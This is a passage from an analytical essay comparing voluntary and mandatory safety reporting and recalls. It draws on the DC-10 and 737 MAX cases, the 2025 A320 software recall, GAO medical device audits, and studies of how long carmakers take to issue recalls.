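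The FAA's doubt is justified for an order that covered only the support plate. But the draft directive might have gone further, since the agency describes it in one place as requiring a redesign of the closing mechanism. A directive would also have alerted the Turkish authorities, and someone might then have looked at the door itself. After the crash, FAA inspectors checked DC-10s in person. By accepting bulletins, the agency let the manufacturer choose both the remedy and the timetable, and the manufacturer chose a remedy that depended heavily on people. The worker who closed the door at Orly could read neither the English nor the French instructions beside the window, and nobody had taught him what the window was for. The French commission also judged that the window was too small. The case is good evidence that this voluntary fix failed, but much weaker evidence that making the same fix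 mandatory would have worked.

Later door failures are also evidence against relying on binding orders alone. In February 1989 a cargo door tore off a United Airlines Boeing 747 after takeoff from Honolulu, and nine passengers were lost at sea. A similar door had opened on a Pan Am 747 in 1987. In 1988 the FAA had ordered airlines to strengthen the locks, but it gave them well over a year, and United had not yet modified this aircraft. The NTSB blamed the slow response on both Boeing and the FAA. The FAA reviewed the cargo doors on other airliners only after the United accident and another the following month, 15 years after the Paris crash.

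### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX crashed twice within five months, during its second year in service. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft had a program called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In each crash, one sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

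During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. FAA staff who took part in test flights knew of the change, but the agency's engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not, according to Courthouse News. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that the Transportation Department's Inspector General found Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing the change. Boeing replied that it was committed to transparency with the FAA. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. A jury acquitted one of the two of fraud the following year.

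One of Boeing's own test pilots had also taken more than 10 seconds to recognise and respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a flight simulator, whereas federal guidelines assumed that pilots would react within four. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, called Boeing's silence about this result inexcusable. It acknowledged that no rule had required the company to share the result, as Business Jet Traveler notes.

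The disabled warning on the MAX is the clearest case of a manufacturer knowing about a defect and neither fixing nor reporting it promptly. Every MAX should have alerted its pilots when its two sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional display, so it did not work on about 80% of the fleet. Boeing says its engineers discovered the error in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. After an internal review, the company concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety and put off the correction to a software update planned for 2020. It told the FAA only after the Lion Air crash, more than a year after the discovery.

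A working alert probably would not have prevented that crash by itself, since it would not have stopped MCAS. But the Indonesian investigators listed its absence as a contributing factor. The same faulty sensor had caused trouble on the aircraft's previous flight, and the alert could have helped mechanics find it. The FAA later rated the defect as low risk, so Boeing's review was not absurd. However, only Boeing was in a position to make that judgement, and it was assessing its own mistake.

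After the Lion Air crash, the authorities acted quickly but chose the wrong remedy. Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November 2018 about how pilots should respond if the nose dropped, and the FAA turned it into an emergency directive the next day. Neither document mentioned MCAS. In December an FAA analysis estimated that without a correction the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency believed the new instructions would protect passengers while Boeing rewrote the software, so it let the aircraft keep flying. The directive bound airlines almost at once, but 157 more people died in a second crash. Like the window in the DC-10's door, the interim remedy relied on a person to catch a failure in the aircraft.

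After the Ethiopian crash, China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the European Union on 12 March, and Canada and then the United States on 13 March. Boeing had been expressing full confidence in the aircraft and recommended suspending flights only on 13 March. Most of the world had already stopped them by then, so the manufacturer and its home regulator were among the last to act, although they had the same evidence that had persuaded others. The FAA let the MAX return in November 2020 under a directive that required new MCAS software and a working alert.

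To explain Boeing's delay, the House investigators stressed the pressure to keep production on schedule. Rick Larsen, who chaired the aviation subcommittee, told reporters that managers had installed countdown clocks in conference rooms, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane crashes*. The investigators also concluded that the FAA had grown too close to the company. If so, that closeness weakened the oversight that is supposed to catch a manufacturer's bad judgement.

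### What manufacturers must report

Both companies operated under a federal reporting rule, 14 CFR 21.3, which the FAA adopted in 1970. It was already in force when the door came off near Windsor, and it still applies. According to the FAA's *Changes to FAR Parts 21, 37, 121, 127, 135, and 145*, the agency first proposed that manufacturers report within four hours, but settled on 24 after they objected that four hours gave them no time to investigate.

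A manufacturer must report a failure if it determines that the failure has led to one of 13 listed occurrences, such as a fire or interference with normal control of the aircraft. It must also report a defect in a part that has left its quality control system if it determines that the defect could lead to one of these occurrences. The FAA's *Reporting of failures, malfunctions, and defects* (2011) exempts failures that the manufacturer determines were caused by improper maintenance or improper use, and failures that someone else has already reported to the FAA. The rule still depended on what the manufacturer "determines" when ARSA, a trade association for repair stations, reprinted it in a training quiz (2023).

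That word matters in both cases. A cargo door that is hard to close on the ground is not on the list, and a manufacturer could easily attribute a forced handle to improper use. The 100 or so complaints before Windsor would have required a report only if McDonnell Douglas had concluded that they pointed to a defect that could endanger a flight. Applegate reached that conclusion, but Convair probably had no duty to report it, because the rule applies to companies that hold or license the FAA's approvals. The missing alert on the MAX was not on the list either, which includes the failure of more than one altitude, airspeed or attitude instrument but not the absence of a warning. Once Boeing's review had decided that safety was unaffected, the rule probably did not require Boeing to contact the FAA.

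The FAA can learn of faults in other ways, including confidential reports from pilots, but it depends on manufacturers even when it wants to issue a directive. If an investigation shows that a product is unsafe, the company must, on request, give the agency its findings and the technical data needed for the directive. Until 2011 this requirement covered only certain approved equipment, but it now applies to anyone with FAA approval to manufacture aircraft or parts.

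In December 2020, three months after House investigators urged a disclosure requirement, Congress addressed part of the gap with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Airliner makers must now give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs. For any system that moves the flight controls without a command from the pilots, this expressly includes how the system works and how it can fail. Makers must also disclose any later discovery that would materially change what they submitted. A knowing violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, far less than the price of one airliner.

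The Act also limits how far the FAA can delegate its work to the manufacturer. The agency has long authorised Boeing employees to approve parts of the company's designs on its behalf. Before it delegates approval of new or unusual features of critical systems, it must now review the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. The MCAS assessment had gone wrong in those assumptions. The disclosure duty matters more to the question of voluntary judgement, because it applies to a type of system, whether or not the manufacturer has concluded that anything is wrong with it. MCAS would clearly have fallen under this duty. It is less clear whether the disabled alert would have, since an alert does not move the controls.

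### The Airbus A320 software recall

Airbus did much better in 2025. On 30 October a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched downwards, and at least 15 people went to hospital after it diverted to Tampa. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running a recent version of its software. On 28 November it told airlines to restore the earlier version or replace the computer on about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family in service. The instruction came during the Thanksgiving weekend, one of the busiest of the year for American airlines. By 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work.

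European regulators made the action binding on the same day that Airbus announced it, and the FAA followed with its own emergency directive. Airbus had consulted the authorities beforehand and told airlines that a directive was coming. Airlines were free to ignore the voluntary recall for only a few hours, so nobody can say how many would have cancelled holiday flights on Airbus's advice alone. There is clearer evidence that Airbus itself was willing to act, because the company drew worldwide attention to a fault in its best-selling aircraft after one known incident, in which nobody had died.

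Airbus's decision was also unusually easy. Restoring the old software took a few hours per aircraft, airlines bore much of the disruption, and the incident was already public. A redesigned cargo door or a stronger floor would have cost McDonnell Douglas and its customers far more, and Boeing had no earlier version of MCAS that it could simply put back. The economic models predict that companies will act when a remedy is cheap and the fault is likely to come out. Airbus's conduct fits both that prediction and a real concern for safety. Even so, the affected aircraft kept flying for the four weeks between the JetBlue flight and the recall.

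Successful fixes rarely become famous. Because investigators start from an accident, their reports can explain in detail how a warning was missed or why a remedy failed, but not how often manufacturers fix a fault in time. Many airlines modified their DC-10s voluntarily and retrained their ground staff. Even if manufacturers had promptly corrected 99 of every 100 dangerous defects, the crash reports would still be about the one they missed. Estimating the success rate would require a list of all known defects, including those that never hurt anyone, and the date each manufacturer first learned of them. Reports under 14 CFR 21.3 cannot supply that list, because they leave out whatever a company decided was not a reportable defect. The A320 case doesn't show how manufacturers handle faults that haven't yet hurt anyone, since Airbus acted after passengers had been injured. A fault that a manufacturer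 finds privately in its own laboratory is a harder test of whether it will act.

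## Medical devices: official audits before and after reporting became compulsory

Auditors, unlike crash investigators, can start from a sample of hospitals, recalls or reports and trace what happened to each one. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and was called the General Accounting Office until 2004, has done this for medical devices since the early 1980s. Its early audits date from before and after 13 December 1984, when the FDA's mandatory reporting rule for device manufacturers took effect. They come close to a direct comparison of voluntary and mandatory reporting, although other things also changed in those years.

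### What hospitals knew in 1984

According to GAO's *Federal Regulation of Medical Devices* (1983), the FDA had no comprehensive system for collecting reports of device problems and rarely looked for trends across similar products. GAO then tried to measure how much the agency was missing. It sent questionnaires to a national sample of 2,038 community hospitals, asking staff about significant problems in 1984 with one of ten devices, and 1,651 hospitals replied. Experts had picked devices that were likely to cause problems, including heart valves, infusion pumps and anaesthesia machines. When a hospital had reported a problem to an outside organisation, the auditors contacted that organisation, and then whoever it had told, until they reached the FDA or found that the report had gone no further.

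*Medical Devices* (Chelimsky, 1987) presented GAO's findings to Congress. If every hospital in the country had named one significant device problem, there would have been about 1,175 problems, plus or minus 115. A patient was injured in 9% of them, and about another 37% could have led to serious injury or death. Hospitals reported 51% of the problems to someone outside the hospital. The auditors found only 12% in manufacturers' central files and less than 1% at the FDA.

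Most reports from hospitals never reached the manufacturer's head office. Hospital staff usually reported by word of mouth, often to a regional sales office or an independent distributor that did not pass the message on. Staff were almost twice as likely to report a problem if the device was under a warranty or service contract, which suggests that many of them reported mainly to get a repair. They were less likely to report a problem to anyone outside the hospital if it had injured a patient, and nobody reported the one death in the sample.

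The 1% figure makes the situation look somewhat worse than it was. Wear and tear caused about a third of the problems, and hospitals usually took their own steps to prevent a repeat. GAO accepted in *Medical Devices* (1986) that the FDA did not need to hear about every fault. But a hospital that repairs its own pump cannot know that the same part is failing in other hospitals unless somebody collects the reports. The study is also weaker evidence against manufacturers than the figure suggests, because many of them never received the information. GAO therefore expected the new rule, which did not apply to hospitals or independent distributors, to bring only a slight improvement. The health department replied that the rule would solve many of the problems and that it wanted to see the results before going further.

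### The rule of December 1984

Manufacturers and importers now had to report whenever they became aware of information that "reasonably suggests" a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They also had to report a malfunction likely to do so if it happened again, so the rule covered some near misses. This duty was stricter than the one in aviation, which depends on the manufacturer's own determination and exempts improper use. The FDA wanted reports of deaths from user error too, because better labels or training might prevent similar deaths.

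GAO's *Medical Devices* (1989), an audit of the mandatory reporting rule's first three years, put the total at about 18,000 reports a year, compared with about 2,500 under the voluntary system. The increase is good evidence that manufacturers had been leaving a lot of information unreported, whether deliberately or not.

In *Medical Devices*, Bowsher (1989), then head of the GAO, testified that only a quarter of the manufacturers the FDA expected to report did so in any given year. The FDA could not tell whether the rest had nothing to report or were breaking the law. When it inspected a group of companies, a third did not know that the reporting rule existed. The group was not a random sample, so the share in the whole industry could have been higher or lower.

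In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms with bad results can hide in the same way. To make a lack of reports more informative, GAO proposed that each manufacturer declare once a year either that it had had no reportable events, or how many reports it had filed and that it knew of no other reportable events. The FDA rejected the idea as a burden without benefits, but its final rule in 1995 included an annual certificate. After companies objected that signing could expose them to lawsuits, the FDA said it would revise the requirement.

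The FDA also struggled to use the reports it did receive. More than 10,000 malfunction reports still needed some analysis, and over two-thirds of the reports from 1985 to 1987 ended without a clear outcome, such as a recall or a finding that the information was insufficient.

### Recalls that the FDA heard about from others

Recalls increased at about the same time. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (August 1989) lists 1,635 recalls in fiscal years 1983 to 1988. There were at most 200 a year before 1985 and about 300 a year afterwards, with the largest increase, of 108 recalls, between 1984 and 1985.

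GAO mentioned three possible causes of the increase in recalls: the reporting rule, the growing complexity of devices, and more active monitoring by the FDA. Its study only described the recalls, so it could not separate these causes. Complexity is unlikely to have risen enough in a single year to explain the increase, while the timing fits the rule, which took effect early in fiscal 1985. Manufacturers may also have recalled no more devices than before, with the FDA hearing about more of their recalls. No law required companies to tell the agency about a recall, so GAO could count only those the FDA had discovered or been told about.

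GAO's follow-up that October, also titled *Medical Device Recalls* (1989), examined 70 of these recalls in two overlapping groups. The first consisted of the 48 recalls that the FDA had put in class I, its most serious category, because the device was reasonably likely to cause death or serious harm. The second consisted of 28 recalls of devices that had passed the FDA's strictest premarket review but turned out to have a design fault. Some records were incomplete, so the totals in the table vary.

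| | Class I recalls | Approved devices with design faults |
|---|---|---|
| FDA learned of the recall from someone other than the manufacturer | 17 of 40 | 9 of 21 |
| FDA learned of it only after it had begun | 18 of 41 | 8 of 19 |
| No report under the 1984 rule when the FDA assessed the danger | About half | 14 of 22 |
| At least one patient had died | 17 of 48 | 4 of 28 |

Manufacturers started all of these recalls themselves, without a formal request from the FDA. This counts in their favour, especially as the FDA could not order a recall without going to court. But the agency learned of 43% of the recalls in each group from its own inspectors, users or the manufacturer's competitors. The companies broke no law by not telling the FDA about the recalls. Their failure to report the problems behind them is harder to excuse, because GAO thought the 1984 rule required a report of any event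 serious enough for a class I recall. Some companies may have acted before anyone was hurt, but more than half of the class I recalls involved at least one death or injury.

### Seventy complaints about one monitor

The most detailed case concerns Aequitron Medical's Model 8200, a home apnea monitor that sounded an alarm when a patient, typically a baby, stopped breathing. A member of the public told GAO that the company had not reported numerous deaths. GAO's audit report, *Medical Devices* (1990), states that Aequitron's own files contained 70 complaints from 1983 to 1989 that mentioned a death. The company had sent the FDA seven reports of deaths.

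The other 63 were not all violations. Many of the entries recorded only that someone had returned the monitor for a check after a death, and that it had passed. Aequitron might not have had to report a death if the patient had not been connected to the monitor, or if the alarm had sounded and the patient could not be revived. But passing a later test did not show that the monitor had worked at the time, since this type of monitor can miss a real event even when no part is broken. When the FDA reviewed a sample of the company's records in May 1988, it found ten complaints that Aequitron should have reported, four of which alleged a death.

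Aequitron attributed the gap to a different interpretation of the rule. Under pressure from the FDA, it reviewed its records and filed at least 150 more reports, 144 of them about confirmed alarm failures. It also wrote a new reporting policy, which the FDA accepted in June 1989. GAO pointed out that this policy was also wrong, because it required a report only if someone had confirmed or observed a malfunction, while the rule required one if there was a reasonable suggestion that the device had played a part. The health department agreed. Later that year the company decided to report every death and serious injury it heard of, "whether justified or not".

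According to GAO's *Medical Device Problem Reporting* (1990), the FDA formally inspected the company eight times between 1984 and 1989 but did not identify the underreporting until about four years after the rule took effect. The health department objected that this was a worst-case scenario. It said that apnea monitors are unusual because families use them at home, so many complaints come from people with no medical training, and that other manufacturers had filed thousands of reports that led to recalls and seizures. GAO agreed that one company could not represent the industry. Still, the case shows that the reporting threshold left much to the manufacturer's judgement, even though its wording was stricter than aviation's.

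### The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990

Congress responded in November 1990 with a law that addressed several of these gaps. Hospitals, nursing homes and other facilities that use devices had to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. Distributors had to report too. The law also addressed an obstacle to recalls. According to GAO in 1998, a House committee had worried that manufacturers could not trace critical devices, such as heart valves and pacemakers, to the patients who had them.

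The Act also required manufacturers to report recalls to the FDA, though the agency did not issue the detailed rule until 1997. A manufacturer that removes or corrects a device to reduce a health risk must now tell the agency within ten working days of starting.

Finally, the FDA received the power to order a recall. Until then it could seize dangerous goods, but it could only request a recall, and a company that refused faced no penalty. The trade publication Pink Sheet reported in *GAO on FDA recall authority* that GAO had called for a change at a hearing in November 1989. Under the new power, if the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a device will cause death or serious harm, it can order the manufacturer to stop distributing it immediately and to tell hospitals and doctors to stop using it. The FDA must then give the company an opportunity for a hearing before it can extend the order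 to a recall or withdraw it.

### More reports, little follow-up

The FDA was slow to put the reporting duties into practice. GAO's *Safe Medical Devices* (1994) noted that the agency had not issued the final regulation by January of that year and that many device users did not know what they had to report. The FDA published the regulation in December 1995, and it took effect in July 1996.

GAO produced *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) because the 1990 Act required it to check how well hospitals complied. Manufacturers had filed about 75,200 reports in fiscal years 1987 to 1990 and about 282,700 in the next four years, almost four times as many. Complaints about silicone breast implants made up nearly a third of the reports from 1992 to 1994. Removing a third of the later total still leaves about two and a half times the earlier one. FDA officials thought manufacturers were also complying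 better with the law, but GAO could not tell how much of the increase came from information supplied by hospitals, because manufacturers had not been required to identify their sources.

Hospitals reported much less than Congress had hoped. The Congressional Budget Office had predicted about 40,000 extra reports a year, but the FDA received about 3,200 from all the facilities covered. In fiscal years 1992 to 1995, these facilities reported 978 deaths, while manufacturers reported 5,976. Part of the difference arose because manufacturers had to pass on every report from a health professional, even if they believed their device was not to blame. But FDA officials and medical representatives said that facility staff also feared lawsuits, particularly when a user's mistake was involved. When the FDA reviewed the written reporting procedures of 119 facilities, only nine matched its guidance. The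 legal duty produced far more information from manufacturers, which the FDA could inspect, than from the tens of thousands of hospitals and nursing homes, which it mostly could not inspect.

The FDA's follow-up was the weakest part of the system. Between March 1994 and April 1995 it built up a backlog of about 48,900 malfunction reports because it gave priority to deaths and injuries. GAO also traced what happened after 30 reports of events that manufacturers had learned about from hospitals and other facilities. In 29 cases, the file contained neither the cause of the problem nor any corrective action. In the remaining case, the FDA had concluded that the device was not responsible. An analyst who reviewed the 30 cases with the auditors said the agency was still monitoring 16 of them and had not identified a cause.

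A device may have been fixed even if its file recorded no outcome. FDA officials said that recording the outcome of every report would take too many staff, and that they could investigate only a small share of reports anyway. They also had examples of reports that had led to action. Between 1990 and 1995, 102 reports of patients trapped in hospital bed rails, 68 of whom died, led to a safety alert to 94,000 recipients. In 1985, a child plugged the loose lead of an apnea monitor into a power cord and electrocuted a baby. The FDA chose a voluntary plan because it was the fastest option, and wrote to 31 manufacturers asking them to check their designs. All 31 either changed their leads or explained why their product was safe. After further accidents, the FDA made protected connectors compulsory in 1997.

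The FDA said a quarter of its 4,365 classified recalls from 1985 to 1995 were associated with problem reports. So the reports were useful, but most recalls apparently happened without them.

Some manufacturers proposed to reduce the FDA's workload by no longer reporting malfunctions that had hurt nobody, which made up about a third of their reports. They argued that they already investigated such faults themselves and that inspectors could read the results. An FDA official answered that this was a choice between a system that prevents injuries and one that reacts to them. The official was right that the FDA would lose a chance to prevent injuries, but it was getting only part of that benefit from the reports. It said it had screened the malfunction reports in its backlog for urgent hazards, but it put off processing and fully reviewing them for nearly two years.

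The number of reports has kept growing. In 2008, FDA officials told the auditors that the agency still could not review all the reports it received, according to a later GAO audit, also titled *Medical Devices*. The agency now receives between 2 and 4 million a year.

### Four recall orders since 1990

GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (December 2025) covers the 3,934 recalls that manufacturers began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. About 9% were class I. GAO sorted them by who found the problem and who started the recall.

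| How the recall began | Number |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer found the problem and recalled the device | 3,788 (96%) |
| FDA found the problem and the manufacturer then recalled the device | 145 (4%) |
| FDA formally requested a recall and the manufacturer agreed | 1 |
| FDA ordered a recall | 0 |

The FDA has ordered only four recalls since it gained the power to do so. They were for a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution, and the last was in 1992.

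These figures can be read as evidence that voluntary recall works, since manufacturers find nearly all the problems and act before the FDA has to force them. The FDA made only one formal request, and it would presumably have had to make more if companies often refused to recall dangerous devices. But manufacturers may also start recalls because they know the FDA could order one. The FDA can change a company's plan in a recall it has ordered but not in a voluntary one, which gives the company good reason to act first. If so, the 96% depends partly on the law and cannot show what companies would do without it.

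The other reading is that the order is too slow to use. FDA officials told GAO that the process is long and takes a lot of staff time, so they negotiate even when they disagree with the company. In a voluntary recall, the manufacturer decides whom to warn and what to tell them, and the FDA can only recommend changes. One company refused to issue a press notice that the agency wanted. Others wrote to doctors but saw no need to contact patients. Another proposed changing a device's instructions when the FDA wanted the device off the market, and agreed to remove it only after several teleconferences. *FDA Fails to Protect Americans from Medical Device Industry*, published by the left-leaning Center for Economic and Policy Research, is harsher. It argues that manufacturers control the reporting system and that delayed recalls have contributed to tens of thousands of injuries and deaths.

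The cases GAO describes are not conclusive, but some show long delays. In 2023 an FDA inspector discovered that a company's warming blankets had been burning patients' skin and that the company had broken the law by not reporting the burns. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the company began its recall that December. The manufacturer of a breathing tube that could block a patient's airway responded faster at first, sending its customers a safety notice two days after the FDA warned hospitals in 2022. But it did not tell them to stop using the tube until July 2024, by which time it had received 77 complaints.

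The FDA can order a company to stop distributing a device before any hearing, so the procedure is faster in an emergency than its reputation suggests and may not be the main obstacle. Staff shortages seem at least as important. Officials said they often skipped in-person checks on whether a recall had reached the right people, and a federal hiring freeze in early 2025 stopped them from filling three new posts. They added that new powers might be useless without more staff. GAO recommended that the health department plan its staffing and consider whether the FDA needs authority over how voluntary recalls are run. The department accepted the first recommendation and said it would consider the second.

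On balance, the audit is good evidence that manufacturers rarely refuse outright to recall a device, but much weaker evidence of how long they wait before recalling one. GAO measured time from the day a recall began, and its data do not include when the company first learned of the fault, or any fault that never led to a recall. Statistical studies of managers' recall decisions address timing more directly.

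### Delay inside the company

*Late Adverse Event Reporting from Medical Device Manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration* (Everhart et al., 2025) examined about 4.4 million manufacturer reports on events from September 2019 to the end of 2022. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report. About 71% of the reports arrived on time, while about 9% took more than six months, and many others lacked usable dates. Three companies accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the average is a poor guide to a typical manufacturer. The study could not count events that companies never reported.

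Lawsuits and inspections have revealed more about what happens before a report or a recall. In March 2005 Joshua Oukrop, a 21-year-old student with a heart condition, died on a cycling trip in Utah. His implanted defibrillator, made by Guidant, had short-circuited when it should have shocked his heart back into rhythm. Guidant had known since 2002 that this model could short-circuit. It corrected the fault in new units that year but kept selling older ones from stock, and it did not tell doctors until May 2005, when the *New York Times* was about to publish the story. A recall followed in June.

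Guidant replied that failures were very rare. It knew of about 26 in a model that some 24,000 people had received. Replacing a defibrillator requires surgery, which carries a risk of infection, and for many patients that risk may well have been greater than the risk of leaving the device in place. This was a reasonable argument against replacing every unit, but a poor one for keeping doctors uninformed, since they could have weighed the risks for each patient. It does not explain why Guidant kept selling old stock, because new patients could have received corrected units without extra surgery. Guidant, by then part of Boston Scientific, later pleaded guilty to making a false statement to the FDA and failing to notify it promptly of a correction. In 2011 a court ordered it to pay $296 million.

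In a larger case, Philips began a recall in June 2021 that eventually covered about 5.5 million breathing machines worldwide, most of them for people with sleep apnea. The foam that muffled the machines' noise could break down, and patients could inhale particles or gases from it. FDA inspectors later found that the company had known of problems with the foam since at least 2015. The FDA received 30 reports linked to the breakdown of the foam from 2011 to April 2021, and more than 21,000 in the year that followed.

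Philips said it had received few complaints before 2021, assessed them case by case, and acted once it understood how significant the problem might be. It also said later tests on its most common models found that the foam was unlikely to cause appreciable harm. The FDA replied that the tests were not enough to determine the risk. By the time Philips stopped selling the machines in the United States in 2024, the agency had received over 500 reports of deaths associated with them. Such reports do not establish the cause of death, and many people filed them only after the recall had become news. The company settled injury claims for $1.1 billion that year without admitting fault.

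The uncertainty about harm makes it hard to say how many people an earlier recall would have protected. It does not justify the years in which the FDA and patients knew almost nothing, because the reporting rule applies when there is a reasonable suggestion of danger, even without proof. In March 2022, nine months after the recall began, the FDA issued a legal order requiring Philips to notify patients properly, because many still did not know that their machine was affected. The FDA did not order the recall itself, which was formally voluntary and would presumably count among the 96% in GAO's figures in which the manufacturer found the problem.

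## What statistical studies and experiments show about recall decisions

Carmakers leave a clearer record of delay than the device makers that GAO audited. When a carmaker recalls a vehicle in the United States, it must send NHTSA a chronology of the main events that led to the decision, and the first entry usually gives the date the company learned of the problem.

### How long carmakers take

NHTSA publishes these chronologies but had not analysed them in bulk, because the text is long and unstructured. For *The Recall Decision Exposed*, Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022) had 12 research assistants go through 82,785 files and extract the dates for 2,120 recalls by 27 carmakers from 2009 to 2018. On average, 282 days passed between a company's first awareness of a defect and its recall. Average delays for individual carmakers ranged from 124 days at Jaguar to 733 at Suzuki. Across the 198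 recalls by General Motors (GM), the delay ranged from 5 to 2,581 days.

Federal rules give a carmaker five working days to report a safety defect. As in aviation, that period starts only when the company determines that the defect exists. Most of those 282 days therefore come before the reporting period starts, and a carmaker can usually take that time lawfully unless NHTSA can show that the company should have identified the defect sooner.

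The main weakness of these figures is that each company reports for itself when it first learned of a problem. Astvansh and colleagues checked these dates against 1.6 million complaints from drivers to NHTSA and found only 21 recalls in which a matching complaint came before the company's date. This is reassuring about problems the public had noticed, but complaints can't show what engineers knew from their own files.

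Medical companies appear to be quicker. Carrier Management (2022) quotes a researcher's figure of about 90 days for FDA-regulated products, whose makers must state the date they became aware of the defect. The roughly threefold gap may partly reflect differences in how the two industries date awareness, so it may overstate any difference in conscientiousness.

### Severity, cost and an unclear cause

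Carmakers typically take longer to issue a recall when the fault is more severe, according to a study by Meike Eilert and three colleagues reported in Vath (2017), *Moore School research finds more severe product issues typically delay recalls*. Satish Jayachandran, one of the four, suggested that people don't want to admit to a serious problem, which also worsens communication inside the company, and that a serious problem takes more investigation. Reluctance to admit a problem counts against trusting manufacturers' judgement much more than the need for investigation does, but the study could not separate the two effects.

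The study was also fairly narrow. It covered 201 recalls between 1999 and 2012, all of which followed a formal NHTSA investigation, and it counted only the time after that investigation opened. The choice of starting point can greatly change how carmakers rank. Toyota was the fastest carmaker in that sample, at 214 days, but one of the slower ones in the data from company chronologies, at 429. The two samples cover different years, but that probably doesn't explain such a large reversal.

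Carmakers also took longer to make larger recalls, which generally cost more. The average was 125 days for recalls of fewer than 100 vehicles and 571 days for recalls of more than half a million. Larger cases involve more investigation, but the number of steps in the chronologies rose only from 4.0 to 7.5, so the average time per step more than doubled. Carmakers may have been reluctant to pay, or tracing a fault across several models may have slowed every step.

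Company records cannot establish how managers reasoned about a recall, so Ball, Shah and Donohue (2018) ran an experiment, reported in *The decision to recall*. They gave hypothetical recall decisions to 167 managers at a large medical device company, varying the details at random, then repeated the test with 614 people recruited online. Participants were more likely to recall a device if they understood the root cause of the defect, and less likely if doctors could spot the defect before using the device.

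In a further test with 372 people, a detectable defect made a recall less likely, and expected harm to patients explained this more than expected cost did. Participants assumed that doctors would catch the faulty devices. In The Conversation's *Recalls of medical devices and drugs are up*, Ball wrote that the managers had not realised they were relying on doctors to do this, and that the companies involved used the result to train their staff. McDonnell Douglas similarly relied on ground workers to spot problems when it put a window in the DC-10's cargo door.

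The researchers assigned the details at random, so the experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than any comparison of past recalls. But the managers all worked for one company, and their bonuses did not depend on their answers. The pressures of a real case could easily be stronger than the effects the experiment measured.

Studies of real car recalls have found that ambiguity causes delay. *Management of Product Recall in the Automobile Industry*, a doctoral thesis covering 991 recalls from 1993 to 2019, used text analysis to measure how closely drivers' complaints matched the eventual defect. Relevant complaints sped up a recall and ambiguous ones slowed it down. Ni and Huang (2018), in *Discovery-to-Recall in the Automotive Industry*, found that carmakers with more past recalls decided faster, which suggests that some delay comes from inexperience at diagnosing faults.

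If the same holds for AI, that is worrying, because developers often cannot trace why a model misbehaved. But restoring an earlier model is far cheaper than replacing an implant.

An injury can remove doubt about whether a recall is needed. strategy+business' *Shortening the Time Line for a Recall* describes research by Hora, Bapuji and Roth on American toys, which found that companies took longer to make preventive recalls, before any reported injury, than to make recalls in response to one. The researchers measured from the day the toy first went on sale because they didn't know when each company had discovered the fault. Companies may therefore have taken longer to find harmless-looking faults, rather than ignoring them.

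### Rivals, reporters and investors

A recall tends to hurt a company's share price less when it follows other companies' recalls. *Hiding in the Herd* (Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues, 2022) studied 3,117 car recalls over 48 years using a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes another more likely for a while. It found that 73% of recalls came in clusters. A typical cluster started after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and contained between seven and eight recalls after the first. The first company's share price penalty was up to 67% larger than the penalty for those that followed.

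The price difference gives carmakers a motive to wait for another company to recall first. Clustering alone would not prove that they wait, because a faulty part from a shared supplier can force several carmakers to issue recalls at once. Takata's airbags did this on a huge scale, and nearly half of the chronologies that Astvansh and colleagues read involved a supplier. In the University of Notre Dame's *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*, the researchers who studied clustering proposed requiring carmakers to state when they first knew of a defect. Most chronologies already contain that date, but a separate entry for it would make slow companies much easier to spot.

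News coverage can increase voluntary recalls. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (Astvansh, Wang and Shi, 2022) tracked 22 car brands monthly from June 2009 to December 2020. When news reports about a brand's safety rose from one a month to nine, the number of vehicles it voluntarily recalled the next month, relative to its sales, rose by 75% of the average. The effect appeared only for life-threatening defects and was stronger when coverage was negative. News had no such effect on recalls that followed an NHTSA investigation.

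A brand with dangerous cars will attract both more news and more recalls, so a simple correlation between the two would not show whether coverage affects recalls. The researchers therefore used press coverage of environmental, social and governance troubles at rival carmakers. Such coverage tends to increase reporting on the whole group, and they assumed that it would not otherwise affect a brand's own recall decisions. *Hiding in the Herd* casts doubt on that assumption by suggesting that carmakers watch their rivals' troubles closely when timing a recall. The direction of the result is plausible, but the 75% figure is less reliable.

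Fear of publicity can also cause the delay in the first place. *Before It's Too Late* models a profit-maximising manufacturer and tests the model on car data. It predicts that a firm will consider postponing a recall when it notices the defect early and when media exposure would hurt sales more. Once reporters have the story, a company gains much less by staying quiet. Guidant's warning to doctors, issued as the *New York Times* prepared to publish, fits this pattern.

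Investors appear to punish delay, which should encourage prompt recalls. Eilert's team found that they did so for car recalls. For medical devices, University of Illinois' *Health Innovation Professor's Research Finds CEO Stock Ownership Affects Medical Device Recall* reports that waiting three more weeks nearly doubled the fall in share price on average, with most of the effect in severe cases. But investors can only punish a recall that happens, so managers who hope the problem will never come to light are weighing a certain loss now against a larger one they may escape.

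### Who runs the company

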